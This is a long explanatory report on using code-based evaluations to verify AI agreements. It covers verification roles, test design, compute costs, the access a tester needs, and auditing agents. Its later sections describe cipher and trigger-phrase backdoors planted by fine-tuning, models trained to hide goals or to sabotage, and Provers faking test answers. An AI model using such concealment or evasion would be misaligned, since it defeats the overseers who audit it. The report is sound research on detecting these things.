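# Code-based evaluation of AI models for verification: how much it can show and what it costs

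## What a code-based evaluation is and why verification needs one

A code-based evaluation is a software program that tests an AI model. It gives the model a set of tasks, records and scores its answers, and writes out a result. AI companies routinely use such programs to compare models. States and regulators could also use them to check that a rival's or a company's model follows an agreed rule, without sending anyone to handle the model.

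*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. One party, the Prover, tries to show that it is following the rule. Another, the Verifier, examines the evidence and draws conclusions. Two rival states that sign the same treaty may each play both roles at once, but when a regulator oversees a company, the company is always the Prover.

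Without the Prover's help, satellites can show that a state is building large data centers and the power plants to feed them, but not what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that methods a state can use on its own are of limited use for verifying rules on computation. So the Prover has to cooperate, and it will hesitate if that means revealing its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they study. Better verification methods can ease it. Their example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic options.

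In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Trump then returned from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen with a promise of "joint guardrails" on AI but no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The two presidents also reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

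### Two checks for one rule

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give an example of a rule that states might want. Every future frontier model would have to undergo specific tests of how much it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicated an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and show in further tests that it had done so, before deploying the model on a large scale.

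To enforce such a rule, the Verifier has to establish the identity of the model: that the one under test is the one the Prover trained and means to release. It also has to establish the model's properties, here that it gives little help to a weapon-builder. Baker and colleagues fit these two checks into a scheme of four subgoals:

- **1A.** The Prover's declared models, and the outputs of those models, came about in the way the Prover claims.
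- **1B.** The declared models, data and code have the required properties. Checking the results of evaluations belongs here.
- **2A.** The Prover has accounted for the use of all its known AI data centers.
- **2B.** Nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation.

Code-based evaluations address subgoal 1B, but they give very little protection if any of the other three subgoals fails. A Prover that can cheat about which model is being tested can submit a weakened copy, get an honest result for it, and release the strong version. A Prover with a secret cluster doesn't need to cheat on the test at all. For these other subgoals, Baker and colleagues look to chips that log their own activity, devices that tap the network between chips, power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and espionage. They limit the scheme to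 large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

The Prover might also refuse the test. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate already raises a presumption of guilt.

### How a program tests a model

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to continue a text. The code splits text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

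The simplest test is an exam. The tester writes a few hundred questions with known answers, say multiple-choice questions on virology. A program sends each question to the model and compares the letter it returns with the answer key. The score is the share of correct answers. When the answer can't be reduced to a letter, the tester needs something else that a program can check. For a programming task, the scoring code runs the model's program on trial inputs. For a hacking task, the tester plants a secret string on the target computer, and the model succeeds if it reports the string. Long written answers are harder to score, so testers often give them to a second AI model with a marking guide. Someone then has to check how reliable the second model is.

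Many of the abilities that worry governments involve carrying out a job over many steps, which an exam does not capture, so testers study them with agent tasks. A model by itself only produces text, so the tester connects it to a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model the task and a list of allowed commands. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a sealed-off computer and returns the output, and the model writes its next command. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on tokens or time. The scoring code then checks the state of the computer to determine whether the job is done.

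The same model may fail a task with poor tools and succeed with better ones. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and much of a tester's work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can.

All of this uses inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes two FLOP for every parameter the model uses to produce it. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would therefore need about 200 billion FLOP for each token. A 500-token exam answer would take 10^14 FLOP, and a million-token agent attempt would take 2 × 10^17, two thousand times as much.

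### Why states may prefer code to visitors

A state that lets a foreign expert examine its best model has little control over what the expert learns. The expert sees how the model answers, how fast it runs and what it refuses to do, overhears the staff, and cannot unlearn any of it. A program is easier to negotiate over, because both sides can read every line before it runs, remove whatever the Prover objects to, and agree on exactly what information leaves the site.

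In the strictest arrangement, only a pass or fail leaves the room, which is one bit of information. The hypothetical model above, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it through a test result. That one bit can still be sensitive. If a model fails because it is too good at breaking into computers, its owner's rival learns something an intelligence service would want to know.

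The arrangement requires a machine that runs the approved program and leaks nothing else. Secure enclaves are designed for this purpose. They are hardware that runs only approved code and hides the data from its operator. Harack and colleagues work with a larger version of the idea, the mutually verified data center, which is a computing site that both sides have inspected and trust not to leak or falsify information.

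A Prover that reads the test questions in advance can train its model on them, or train it to get exactly those questions wrong. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. One way to follow that advice is to let both sides read the harness, the scoring code and the rule that limits the output, while the Verifier keeps the tasks sealed until the run. The Prover then has to accept tasks it has never seen. The one-word output makes this easier to accept, because a hostile task could leak almost nothing to the Verifier.

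The secrecy also makes the result harder for the Verifier to interpret. Suppose the program clears the model because it completed very few of the dangerous tasks. The model may have lacked the ability, but it may also have refused to try, the harness may have crashed on half the tasks, or the instructions may have been clumsy. A person reading the transcripts would probably notice such a problem within minutes, but the program outputs "pass" in every case. Because the parties specify every step of a fixed test before it runs, the test can't follow up an odd result as a human or AI inspector would.

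### Enough information, within a budget

A code-based evaluation is useful to a Verifier if it gives enough information to rely on and fits within the compute and time that the parties are willing to commit. It is hard to settle the first requirement without considering the second, because most of what makes a test more informative also makes it longer.

If the invented model attempts 200 agent tasks five times each, with a million tokens per attempt, the evaluation uses a billion tokens, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1/500,000 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run. A careful Verifier will want more tasks, because 200 may not cover the domain. It will also want more attempts at each task, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and may succeed on the sixth try after failing five times. Longer attempts would also help, because a model that is stuck after a million tokens may get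 through after ten million. Doubling the tasks, doubling the attempts and making each attempt ten times as long would take forty times as much compute, and that covers only one version of one model in one harness.

Time is a separate constraint because a model generates the tokens of an attempt one after another. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours, and one of ten million takes more than two days. Extra chips let more attempts run in parallel but do little to shorten any one of them. A Verifier with a week in a shared data center can run many short attempts or fewer long ones, and the dangerous ability may appear only in the long ones.

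The answer the Verifier needs also sets a minimum cost for the test. If the parties will not pay that much, they can accept more false passes, in which the test clears a model that breaks the rule, or more false alarms, in which it flags a model that keeps the rule. They can also rewrite the claim so that a cheaper test will settle it. The minimum depends a good deal on the model. A model that cannot do even the easy tasks in a domain may need only a short test, while one close to the permitted limit may need a very long one.

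More spending does not reduce some doubts about an evaluation. If the tasks represent the danger poorly, running them a thousand more times will make the score more precise without making it a better measure of the danger.

### Where the verification reports stand

Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verifying rules for data centers. They rate the regulation of data center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort; elsewhere they speak of "a few years". The effort would include building special-purpose verification hardware, installing it in data centers, and setting up a mutually verified data center for computations that protect each side's secrets. They deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites at little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence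 agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. The forecast still depends on states choosing to make the effort, and they would then have to agree to a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

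Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the hardware. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Those that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs, could offer some assurance with little preparation, but those built into chips or attached to them would probably remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. Their report is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews.

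In their November 2024 report on verifying international agreements about AI development, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute address a narrower problem, which is how to run an evaluation securely on another party's model. They consider this nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but think the science of evaluation lags behind. In practice, well-vetted hardware for confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves, still has to be developed, according to Baker and colleagues. The three reports are not fully independent. Scher is also an author of the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

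If Scher and Thiergart are right, the test itself is a harder problem than the secure room around it. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern about the rules. A Verifier might establish beyond doubt that a model scores below some limit on a risk evaluation, but a separate analysis would still have to show that staying below the limit keeps people safe. They leave that analysis to others. Until someone does it, a passing score supports only the claim that the parties wrote down before the test.

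## Stating the claim to be tested and the access it needs

A treaty might forbid its members from releasing any AI model that would let ordinary criminals carry out expert-level attacks on computer networks. No program can check compliance with this rule, because it doesn't define who counts as an ordinary criminal, which attacks are expert-level or how much help a model may give. Before anyone writes a test, the parties have to replace the rule with a claim about something a program can measure.

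Baker and colleagues sketch such replacements for nine rules that states might want. A limit on military AI could become a limit on the use of weapons data in training. A promise to share one's best model with other countries becomes two claims, that the answers those countries receive come from the declared model and that this model outperforms the developer's others. The replacement usually loses part of the original rule's purpose. Baker and colleagues concede that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes, so a state could keep weapons data out of every large model and still get much of what the treaty was meant to deny it.

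### A rule about 200 cyber tasks

Suppose two states agree that neither will release a model unless it solves fewer than 20% of a pool of 200 expert cyber tasks, or fewer than 40 tasks. In each task, the model works as an agent and has to find a secret string on a target computer.

Even "solve" needs a definition, because results vary from one attempt to the next. A model might solve 25 of the tasks every time, another 50 about one time in five, and the remaining 125 never. With one attempt at each task, it would solve about 35 (17.5%) and comply with the rule. If the tester allows five attempts at each task and counts any success, the same model would solve about 59 (29%) and break the rule.

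The two states could choose the single-attempt average, measured with an agreed harness and a limit of a million tokens per attempt. The true value of that score doesn't depend on how many attempts the tester runs, whereas a score that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds rises with more attempts. The drawback is that a real attacker can try again, so the single-attempt average may understate how useful a model that scores 17.5% would be to him.

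The states also have to decide what to assume when the evidence is thin. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. It expresses a rule as a function *g* of the model, and the model complies when *g* is zero or less. For the cyber rule, *g* is the model's score minus 20%, except that a score of exactly 20% is a violation. The tester starts with a presumption about whether the model complies and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough.

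The Prover gains by supplying as little evidence as possible if the Verifier presumes compliance, but has a reason to supply more if the Verifier presumes a violation. Cen and Alur give the example of New York City, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't state which presumption the auditor should start from. A significant result can only reject a presumption, so an auditor who presumes that a tool is fair can never obtain a significant result showing that it is.

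For the cyber rule, it makes sense to presume that a model is over the limit until the test shows otherwise. The states then set the highest chance of a false pass they will accept. This tolerance helps determine how many runs they need.

### Five kinds of claim

The cyber rule is about what a model cannot do. Other rules would be about what it can do, how it compares with an earlier model, how it tends to behave, or how its developer built it. Evidence that settles one kind of claim may be nearly useless for another.

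To show that a model can do something, the tester needs one success that neither luck nor a leaked answer can explain. A state whose partner has promised to share a capable model would want such a success, as would a Verifier trying to prove a violation. A correct answer to one four-option question isn't enough, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. A random 32-character string stored on a target computer is almost impossible to guess, so a model that reports it has either broken into the computer or found the string in a file that the tester forgot to remove.

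A claim that the model cannot do a task is based on its failures in testing. Those failures are evidence only if a model that could do the task would have succeeded under the same conditions, so the tester has to show that the harness worked and that the model made a real attempt.

Suppose instead that the rule allows any model no more capable than one already on the market. The tester runs both models on the same tasks, with the same harness and token limit, and compares the scores. States that already tolerate the older model then don't have to agree on how dangerous a given score is. Some mistakes also cancel out, since a badly worded instruction is likely to hurt both models, but a harness that engineers tuned for the old model may hold back the new one. If both models score close to zero or close to 100%, the comparison reveals very little. The new model may also have gained an ability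 that none of the tasks involve. The Prover also has to keep the old model available, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes as important for repeating an evaluation independently.

Claims about a model's tendencies concern rates. A developer might claim that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and the evidence would be how often it refuses across a large set of requests. The parties have to agree on that set, because the rate depends on how many requests of each sort it includes. A model may refuse nearly every plainly worded request and still help a user who poses as a security instructor. A single failure to refuse would disprove a claim that the model never helps with cyberattacks, but not a claim that it refuses 99% of such requests.

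Finally, a rule may govern how a developer trains or builds a model, for instance by capping the training compute or banning certain data. The model's answers are poor evidence of whether the developer followed such a rule. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that is open to misuse. An outsider who sees only the model's behavior may not be able to tell whether someone trained its safeguards away or the safeguards were never good enough. The Verifier needs the training records and proof that the training they describe produced this particular model.

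### Why failures never quite prove "cannot"

Suppose a model fails one of the cyber tasks on 100 attempts in a row. If its true chance of success were one in a thousand, this would still happen about 90% of the time, and an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would expect around ten successes. More testing can lower the plausible success rate but can't show that it is zero. A better harness or prompt might also have raised the chance of success a hundredfold.

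*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system whose inner workings the tester can't see. Querying can show that a dangerous behavior exists, by producing it, but cannot show that it is absent.

The cyber rule avoids part of this difficulty because it is narrow. It specifies 200 listed tasks, one harness and a million tokens per attempt, and a tester can estimate a score under those conditions as precisely as the parties are willing to pay for. It remains uncertain whether that score supports the broader conclusion that nobody could get much more out of the model.

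Some failures support the broader conclusion better than others. If the model fails even the easy first stages of a task, a better prompt is less likely to help it finish. The same is true if it keeps failing after the tester gives it hints or trains it on similar problems. A wide margin also helps, since a model that scores 3% is much further from breaking the rule than one that scores 19%. This evidence depends on assumptions about how much the model could improve with better prompts, tools and training, and the parties should state those assumptions next to the score.

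### From a score to a harm

The rule exists to prevent harm to people, but even a precise score measures only performance on tasks. The most careful measurement of the gap between task performance and harm comes from biology.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The test doesn't measure how well a beginner with such a model would do in a laboratory, though these scores alone might lead someone to expect good results.

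Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. From late June to late August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced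 them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. More of them also completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the team had not planned in advance, estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help.

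A program could not have replaced this trial. It can check whether a written protocol is correct, but not whether a beginner notices that the cells are dying, contaminates a flask, or recognizes a bad answer and asks the right follow-up question. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image to them. Participants with and without access both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also needed the group without models, because the help a model gives, which researchers call uplift, is the difference in results between the two groups.

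The result does not prove that models give beginners no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

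Novices gained far more from models on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The comparison with the laboratory is loose, because the two studies measured different things and some of the 57 novices had experience evaluating or prompting language models. Still, a tester who saw only the results from the computer-based tasks would have badly overestimated how much models helped novices in the laboratory.

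Wrong advice may be a bigger reason than clumsiness that the models didn't help novices in the lab. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. A program can score the accuracy of each new model's advice, whereas the models tested in an eight-week trial may be out of date by the time the results appear. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, inexperience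 is a weak safeguard, and better advice could create real danger fairly quickly.

States could address the gap by using a cheap automated score as a warning sign and occasionally running a human trial to check how well the score predicts real-world ability. The gap is probably smaller for the cyber rule than in biology, since breaking into a test computer takes much the same commands as breaking into a real one. But most test computers lack the defenders who would notice and respond to an attack on a real network.

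### What each kind of access can settle

The claim also determines how much access to the model the tester needs. The main forms of access compare roughly as follows for the five kinds of claim.

| Access | Can do X | Cannot do X | No more capable than an earlier model | Tends to do Y | Built in way Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Settles it | Weak support | Good support on the tasks tested | Settles the rate for the situations tested | Hardly any |
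| Token probabilities | Adds little | Helps with short answers | Finer comparison | Finer estimate | Hardly any |
| Fine-tuning | Reveals dormant abilities | Much stronger support | Stronger, if the tester trains both models | Shows how easily behavior changes | Hardly any |
| Weights and activations | Adds little | Strongest support, still incomplete | Some support | May expose hidden triggers | Some traces |
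| Training data and code | Suggestive | Suggestive | Suggestive | Suggestive | Settles it, if tied to the model |

Output access, which testers call black-box access, means sending inputs to the model and reading its answers. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it, so Charnock and colleagues include in good black-box access a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and the ability to switch off the filters around the model. They also recommend letting evaluators read the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal from an inability.

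Before a model picks each token, it assigns a probability to every token it might choose. A tester who can read these probabilities learns more from each query. If the model gives the correct letter in an exam question a probability of 0.3, the tester can read that figure from one query. A tester who sees only the chosen letters would need about 320 queries to estimate it to within five percentage points. The benefit is smaller for the cyber tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens in sequence and on how the target computer responds along the way.

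Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further on examples the tester chooses. It is the most direct way to look for an ability that the developer has suppressed rather than removed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a model still fails the cyber tasks after training on similar ones, the evidence that it cannot do them is much stronger. The parties have to limit this training, because with enough of it the tester may be teaching the model to hack rather than finding out whether it already could.

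With access to the weights, a tester can also examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. A tester could ask a model many questions while posing as a conservative or a liberal and find no difference in the answers, but an untried question might still reveal one. If no classifier could tell from the activations which side the user claimed to support, that would be stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. These methods are still imperfect, and Casper and colleagues call the thorough analysis of large models an open challenge. Searching the activations for a user's politics is also much easier than searching them for something as varied as skill at hacking.

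Training data and code are the main evidence for how a developer built a model, and reading them can reveal a bad decision early. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Only in 2019 did the company discover that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked about it two years earlier, but could not have worked out from the formula alone what the feed would show. Similarly, models trained on the same data with the same method can behave quite differently, depending on other settings and on the random numbers used at the start of training.

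### The argument over access

As far as the public knew in 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. In a paper that year, Casper and colleagues compared this to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. They argued for more access largely because of rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A tester who can only send queries has to think of one that causes the failure, but access to the weights makes it possible to calculate which changes to the input would push the model toward it.

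Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system rather than how it was made. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. The same black-box test can be run before release and on models of any design, and the developer has to disclose little. Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot determine a developer's intentions from outputs and that some audits need more access.

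The two papers conflict less than their emphasis suggests. Cen and Alur work mainly with the New York hiring law, which asks how often a tool selects people from different groups, and outputs are enough to measure that. Casper and colleagues worry about behavior that nobody thought to look for. Cen and Alur are too confident in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest Prover might recognize test queries from their wording or origin and fake the answers. Both arguments apply to the cyber rule, whose score is a rate over a fixed list of tasks. Outputs can measure that rate, but it is meaningful only if the model performed as well as it could.

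Charnock and colleagues turned the debate into a scale with three levels:

- **AL1** combines black-box access, including the helpful-only version, with basic information about the model. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and more detail on how the developer ran its own tests. They suggest it for models with significant jumps in ability.
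- **AL3** adds the weights' inner workings, in the form of activations and gradients, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. They suggest it when a decision to release depends on the result, or when technology can protect the developer's secrets.

They match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they admit that others may read the code differently. As of January 2026, they considered AL2 clearly within reach. Companies had already given outsiders some of its elements. AL3 requires white-box access, which no outside evaluator had yet piloted on a closed model. The evidence that white-box access uncovers more comes from models with public weights.

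Code-based evaluation could make the deeper levels of access easier to accept, because a program can use a model's weights without showing them to the person who wrote the program. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors receive a mock model and mock data that they can examine freely, use them to write tests, and then submit the tests to run on the real model and data.

For the cyber rule, the two states could have the program fine-tune a helpful-only version of the model on practice tasks, then run it on the 200 scored tasks with the filters off. Because the Prover will release a different version, the Verifier would still need enough of the training records to establish that both versions come from the same original model and that the Prover didn't remove any hacking skill along with the refusals.

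## Choosing between fixed tests, human inspectors and AI inspectors

The program for the cyber rule is a fixed test, so it would keep running unchanged if something strange happened halfway through. A human or AI inspector could design new tests in response, but would also see much more of the Prover's model.

### What a fixed test can anticipate

A fixed test suits two parties that don't trust each other, because both can read it before it runs. It also applies the same checks to every model, so a Prover can't complain that a hostile inspector looked harder for problems in its model than in others.

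Designers can build checks for invalid results into a fixed test. The program can count harness crashes and model refusals, and print "inconclusive" instead of "pass" if either number is too high. Designers can also add a few easy tasks that any recent model should solve, so that failures on those reveal a broken set-up.

People who write fixed tests can only prepare for problems they think of. Baker and colleagues warn that this may take more foresight than is easy to achieve, though rules on how the Prover formats its data would help. Some attacks on AI companies show how much a test can miss. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and attackers use this service to remove the model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, describe an attack that teaches the model a secret cipher. The model looks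 fairly safe when a tester writes in plain English, but it answers dangerous requests in the cipher. Another attack works only when the user tells the model that it is an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". In one audit, that model gave harmful answers to 10% of a standard set of requests under an ordinary instruction and to 84% under the attacker's.

A tester who knew about these two attacks could add them to the next fixed test. The attacker could then choose a different cipher.

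### What human inspectors add

A human inspector can pursue problems that no one listed in advance. Harack and colleagues think a Verifier would trust a person equipped with all the automated tests somewhat more than the tests alone. They suggest that people could fill in while better tests are under development, make an overall judgment, look for faults in the automated result, or step in when a program raises an alarm. In a similar arrangement for software, Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine confidential source code in tightly controlled rooms.

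People read slowly, however. In the cyber test, 200 attempts of a million tokens each would come to about 150 million words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Harack and colleagues doubt that a person inspecting a huge dataset or model would find much that the tools had missed. They are more hopeful about people inspecting short documents, such as a plan for how the Prover will run a model.

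Because a person can't unlearn a secret, Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors work in a data center on neutral ground, where the Prover approves each piece of data they see. An inspector would send both sides one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from outside the building. Afterwards, the inspector might have to accept a years-long ban on working for any state or leading AI company. At the extreme, inspectors would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

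Baker and colleagues expect Provers to trust inspectors employed by a third party more readily than those employed by a rival state, but third parties may take longer to set up and may lack a major state's intelligence services.

### How much the inspector receives

Many arrangements fall between a fixed test and an inspector who sees everything. Baker and colleagues place them on a scale according to how much information the inspector receives as intermediate results. The scale runs from only a yes or no about compliance to unlimited information. In between, the parties could agree on a fixed amount of information, which might include hints about which of the Prover's declarations deserve a closer look.

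The table shows the most information that different outputs of the cyber test could carry, assuming one attempt per task, a million tokens per attempt, and a model that picks each token from 100,000 possibilities.

| Output | Maximum information | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Only the verdict |
| Pass, fail or inconclusive | 1.6 bits | Whether the test needs another run |
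| Number of tasks solved | 7.7 bits | How close the model is to the limit |
| Pass or fail for each of the 200 tasks | 200 bits | Which kinds of task the model can do |
| Full transcripts | 3.3 billion bits | Why it failed the others |

The list of results can carry at most 200 bits. If both sides already expected the model to have a 17.5% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, the list would carry about 134 bits on average, because most of the results would be failures that both sides expected.

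A common type of encryption key is 128 bits long, so a malicious program could hide a whole key in 200 bits of pass-or-fail results. The Prover therefore has to check how the program produces the results as well as how many there are.

A small allowance can still be useful if the inspector uses it well. Suppose the program prints "pass" and the Verifier may then ask ten yes/no questions, each written as a short program that the Prover reads first. The Verifier might ask whether more than 5% of the attempts ended in a harness error, and then whether the model refused more than ten tasks. Ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 situations, and each question can depend on the answers before it. But an inspector who has never seen a transcript may not think to ask whether the model kept misreading the same instruction.

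An inspector inside the secure site could read the transcripts and send out only the verdict. The danger with a human inspector is that they would remember what they read. An AI inspector could read just as much, and the parties could wipe its memory so that only the verdict left the site.

### What AI inspectors have found so far

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Researchers have since tested several. They usually plant a hidden behavior in a model and see whether an agent can find it without being told what the behavior is.

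Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that had to uncover the hidden goal of a model trained to conceal it. The agent succeeded in 13% of its runs and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Three of four human teams had earlier found the same hidden goal. Four teams is a small sample, and the comparison may overstate the agent's ability because Anthropic had used the same task to develop it.

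In a later and much larger trial, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. The behaviors included flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation as its only tool, it named the right behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best of the extra tools raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved much on conversation alone.

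One of the successes shows that an AI inspector can follow up on a clue, which a fixed test can't do. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation. Another tool had the model write messages as if it were the user, and the model repeatedly wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

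More information sometimes made the agent perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries from a separate auditing program that had tried 106 scenarios on each model, many of them about sabotage. The agent then questioned the model about a third as often and spent many of its questions on ideas from the summaries. It got better at spotting models that deferred to users who were wrong, but it missed many cases of another behavior that it had nearly always found without the summaries.

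These success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find, because all 56 models had something to find. Egler and colleagues did measure false alarms. Their agent audited eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10. It could read the training data and compare each model before and after fine-tuning.

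When the agent could only run a fixed set of 330 harmful requests, it caught 19.4% of the malicious models at a false alarm rate of 1%. With all its tools, which let it rewrite those requests in a cipher or add a suspected trigger phrase, it caught 56.2%. This is fairly direct evidence that adapting a test helps, but the result depends heavily on allowing a single false alarm, because only 100 audits were of benign models. If the parties accepted no false alarms, the same agent would catch only 6.2%.

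Audits with two of the tools took several minutes and cost about $1 each, but they caught only 20.3% of the malicious models at the 1% rate. Egler and colleagues also had another agent review ten such audits and reach its own judgment. This combination caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. The ten audits would cost about $10, plus the cost of the reviewing agent.

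Human and AI inspectors may work best together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign models. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, read the transcripts the agent had scored as most worrying, without knowing which models were which. He identified all five correctly within two hours.

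The agent had flagged the sabotage in nearly all the individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of them into a summary. A Verifier who received only the average scores would have missed two saboteurs. Still, Bowman could finish in two hours only because the agent had sorted the transcripts for him. At five minutes each, reading all 2,100 would have taken 175 hours. The test was also easy in one important way, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

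The agents in these experiments ran on models from 2025. Agents running on newer models would probably do better, but stronger models may also be better at hiding things from the agents inspecting them.

### Who checks the AI inspector

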